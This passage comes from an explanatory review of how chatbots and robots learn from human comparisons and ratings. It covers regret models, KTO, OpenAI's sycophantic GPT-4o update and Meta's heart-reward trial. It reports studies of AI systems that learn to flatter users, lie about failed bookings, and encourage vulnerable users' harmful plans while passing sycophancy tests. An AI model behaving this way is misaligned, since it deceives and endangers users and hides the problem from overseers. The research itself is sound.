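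| White and colleagues, three robot tasks | 20 people | ratings equal or better in the same time |
| Wang and colleagues, chatbot answers | people | about equal when comparisons included strength, best together |

Comparisons beat ratings by a large margin only when the judge never erred and the tasks' raw scores varied enormously. Ratings did best when human time was the constraint or when the items in a pair looked alike. Comparisons helped when a coarse scale gave two good answers the same grade. These results do not establish that comparisons succeeded because people give them more reliably than ratings. Christiano and colleagues made that claim most firmly about robot clips, but the direct tests on such clips did not measure human consistency.

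### What a comparison expresses

Even a perfectly consistent comparison can mislead a program that misreads it. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with better decisions. They measure this by regret, the amount a clip's actions fall short of the best ones available:

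$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The star means that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Regret is therefore the negative of the advantage under the best policy, whereas COACH uses the advantage under the learner's current policy.

In the garden, a clip of the robot going up and then right and a clip of it going up and then back down both have a reward of 0, so the standard model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. With γ at 0.9, the best policy is worth 8.1 from the square above the start, but only 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56 if the robot steps back first. The second clip therefore has a regret of 1.54, and the first has none. With these regrets, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip an 82% chance of being preferred.

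In a more dramatic example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car racing towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the standard model predicts a preference for the first.

The researchers tested which model fits real people by teaching Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a 10×10 grid and asking them to compare short drives. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people who had understood the rules. Guessing gives a typical answer a probability of 50%. The standard model gave it about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model fit people's answers better, but both models left most of their choices unexplained.

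The improvement was more useful for learning. With between about 18 and 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly perfect driving more often than the standard model. With 180 or more, both models always did. Knox and colleagues had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the standard model, which did worse than random driving without them. However, the regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions. These workers had practised the game and knew what everything in it was worth, which is rarely true of someone judging an unfamiliar robot.

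Regret also bears on the complaint that comparisons omit size. Suppose a gamble at even odds either wins 11 or loses 10, and the safe choice gives 0. A person who judges clips by their results will prefer a winning gamble to the safe choice, and the safe choice to a losing gamble. She would give the same answers if the prize were 9, which would make the gamble a bad bet, so the program can't learn from her answers whether to gamble, even if she makes no errors. A person who judges the decisions will prefer gambling when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses, and playing safe when the prize is 9.

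*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the program treats their choices as based on summed reward. The numbers it learns as rewards are then advantages, which are zero for a best move and negative for any other. An agent could simply take the move with the highest advantage, as TAMER does with predicted ratings.

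The way people compare clips can also change. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answered in the delivery game without changing what they had learned about its rewards. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Those who saw a measure weren't told to use it, but their choices shifted significantly towards whichever one they were shown.

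A second experiment, with ten people per group, also succeeded in training participants to judge by reward or by regret. Training people to use regret also produced better reward functions. Training them to use summed reward made their answers fit the standard model more closely but did not improve the reward functions. When participants trained in one game judged clips from another, their answers no longer conformed to one of the two models, perhaps because the procedure was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some settings but not others.

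A designer therefore influences the meaning of a comparison through the screen, the instructions and the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and others in which people changed their judgements when they believed a learning system would use them. They also cite a 2026 paper by D'Alonzo and others that treats collecting preferences as a kind of survey design. Most chatbot training doesn't have to choose between reward and regret, because it treats a whole answer as a single action with nothing after it. The choice matters again when people compare long conversations, in which an early question may earn no reward by itself but make a good answer possible later.

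## User ratings in the training of chatbots

Chatbots get human feedback from people paid to judge answers and from users. The paid judges came first, and they mostly compared answers. Users usually rate one answer at a time by clicking a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart.

### From robot clips to written answers

OpenAI's researchers applied the 2017 method to language models in a series of papers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it on GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text it receives, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues concentrated on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to almost any written request in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

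| | What people judged | Who judged | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | which of four continuations or summaries was best | workers for Scale AI, a data-labelling company | 5,000 choices for continuations, up to 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better | freelancers and agency workers trained by the researchers | 64,832 comparisons |
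| Ouyang and colleagues | how several answers to the same request ranked | 40 contractors | rankings for about 33,000 requests |

All three groups fitted a reward model to these judgements and used its predictions as the reward for training the language model. The first two also adopted the penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used to keep their chatbots close to the original model.

Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons because people in their early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently in numerical ratings. They mention this in a footnote, without figures.

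Their method worked well for style. After 5,000 choices, GPT-2 could continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, and the workers preferred the result to the original model's text in 86% to 88% of cases. For summaries, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Workers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but they slightly preferred the output of a program that just copied the first three sentences. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are also quick to check, which may have appealed to people who wanted to work fast.

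Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their judges much more closely. They sent out comparisons in large batches, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether the judges agreed with them. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

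Ouyang and colleagues first had their contractors write good answers to about 13,000 requests for the model to imitate, then moved on to rankings. The resulting InstructGPT models answered requests much more reliably than GPT-3, the model they started from, and judges preferred the largest one's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the requests but did not judge the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

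### Learning from a single thumb

According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), user ratings are free and suit companies that have a commercial interest in satisfying users and hope to adapt answers to each person. Contractors who rate answers may also not share users' priorities.

A user who clicks a thumbs-up has normally seen only one answer, but the standard method needs two answers to the same request. The user may also click because of an earlier answer or a good mood.

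One solution is to train a reward model to predict the click for each answer separately. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much the lack of pairs matters. They randomly kept one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons and labelled it "good" if it had won and "bad" if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

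Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no reward model at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method first measures how far training has changed the probability of an answer:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

x is the request, y is the answer, π_ref is the model before this training, and π_θ is the model now. If π_θ gives every word of a 100-word answer a 10% higher probability than π_ref does, r is about 9.5.

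The reference point, z₀, is the average r of the answers that the current model would write itself. With the standard settings, the loss for one rated answer is

$$\text{thumbs-up: } 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) \qquad \text{thumbs-down: } 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5, and β is usually 0.1. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller:

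| r of the rated answer | z₀ | Loss after a thumbs-up | Loss after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| −60 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A thumbs-up therefore pushes the answer's probability up and a thumbs-down pushes it down, but the loss depends on the change relative to the model's other answers. Suppose a user likes a clear explanation that happens to end with an exclamation mark. If the model starts adding exclamation marks everywhere, z₀ rises along with r, and the loss hardly improves. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this makes the model learn what was good about the answer. Their argument is an intuition, not a guarantee, because the algorithm treats z₀ as fixed when it calculates each update.

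The last row shows how KTO handles a suspicious rating, in which a user liked an answer that the model gives an extremely low probability. The loss is at its maximum, but the curve is almost flat there, so the rating has very little effect. This is useful if the user clicked the wrong button, but if the answer was good, the model learns little from a rating that could have corrected a large error.

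KTO treats a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a label, since the click gives a direction but no magnitude. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Even with its more limited signal, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO got 53.5% right, compared with 40.0% for DPO. KTO also beat DPO on one model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. An even simpler method, which gave good answers a reward of 1 and bad ones −1, matched DPO on every model except the largest.

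These tests show that an algorithm can learn without pairs if the labels are sound, but they don't show that users' ratings are as good as contractors' comparisons. Like Han's group, Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their single labels by splitting up existing comparisons. A label of "good" therefore meant that someone had seen two answers and preferred that one, which is a more careful judgement than a click in the middle of a conversation.

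### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is known as sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

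OpenAI published two accounts within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added another signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

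OpenAI states this much as fact, but its explanation of the flattery is more tentative. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

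The explanation is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward from thumbs gives them 0.4 and 0.9:

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Two changes that each shift the weight by 0.1 would be safe alone, but together they would make flattery the better choice. These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not given the real weights in either account, or compared versions of the update trained with and without the thumbs ratings. The case therefore doesn't show whether user ratings caused the flattery, or how much of it they caused.

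OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model's results on its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided that their response outweighed the testers' doubts.

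The trial with users was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will look like an improvement in a test that counts approval.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to revise its use of feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI made these promises within a week of the release, so they provide little evidence of how well the changes worked.

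### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a reward based on users' reactions. OpenAI's accounts do not include a comparison of this kind.

Researchers used the heart that people can add to a message from Meta AI by holding a finger on it. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-up. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already like the chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

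Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers built a set of a million messages in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts users had given each version.

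The training data labeled a response negative if the user did not send a heart, so a correct answer counted the same as nonsense if the user closed the app without reacting. The reward model therefore learned to predict hearts, which are an imperfect sign of satisfaction. People tended to send them after warm, encouraging messages and at the end of a conversation. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and gave low scores to some justified refusals.

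To limit the damage, Han and colleagues kept two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on comparisons by paid experts. They then tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million requests for each:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 1,000 messages | about 1.0 | about 1.1 | about 1.28 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
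| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts at the higher weight is well supported, but the 9.7% increase at the lower weight is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. The researchers describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because a reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. The results are still clear enough to show that helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose.

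The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. It also started saying goodbye too early. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the answer with the higher predicted chance of a heart said that it had been nice chatting and wished her a wonderful day. When users typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart.

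Meta's reward model gave goodbyes high scores whether or not the conversation was over. The training scored each message separately, so it did not reward the chatbot for messages that led to more hearts later. The problem therefore differs from a positive reward cycle, though it looks like one, and a discount factor of 0 would not have fixed it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

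The experiment supports OpenAI's suspicion that adding a reward based on user ratings can lead a model away from the behavior its other rewards encourage. It doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused GPT-4o's flattery, since a heart is a more emotional signal and the companies' systems differ. The trial measured how many hearts users gave, and Han and colleagues give no figures on whether more people came back.

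### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

Meta's chatbot became less helpful and a little silly. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user approval could make a model seriously harmful. They couldn't ethically run the test on real people, so they used language models to play the users.

The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round it held a large number of conversations, and the simulated users rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the model with KTO and started the next round. They set up four situations in which a bad answer could earn approval:

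| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in difficulty wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | support for the plan | to encourage it |
| Someone wants to book a trip, but the booking system fails | no mention of the failure | to claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Someone is unsure about a risky activity | good experiences after trying it | to leave out the risks |
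| Someone asks a political question | agreement | to agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid getting caught. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

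A model will unsurprisingly learn to give bad advice if every user rewards it, so in a second experiment the researchers made most of the people in difficulty dislike harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, much as a commercial chatbot can use its memory of earlier conversations. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give them harmful encouragement, while still answering the others appropriately.

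The profiles made this fairly easy, because they described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this description. A bigger limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. For example, the booking system always failed, and risky activities tended to turn out well. The study shows what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but it did not measure how many people would. Ho and colleagues' experiments give some reason to think that real people would reward behaviour that exploits their feedback, since the trainers kept giving treats to dogs that walked the path just to collect them.

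Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language did little to reveal the problem, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. A company that responds to a case like GPT-4o by adding a general sycophancy test could still miss the behaviour, because the test may never include the kind of user who triggers it.

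The researchers also tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as three quarters of it. This barely reduced the harmful advice to people in difficulty, but it improved the scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before each update, which often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filtering model had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

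Paid judges can also be misled, as happened with the copied summaries. But a model normally has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on contractors in general. When users rate the answers, their messages give the model information about them, and training on their approval can teach it to treat each user differently.
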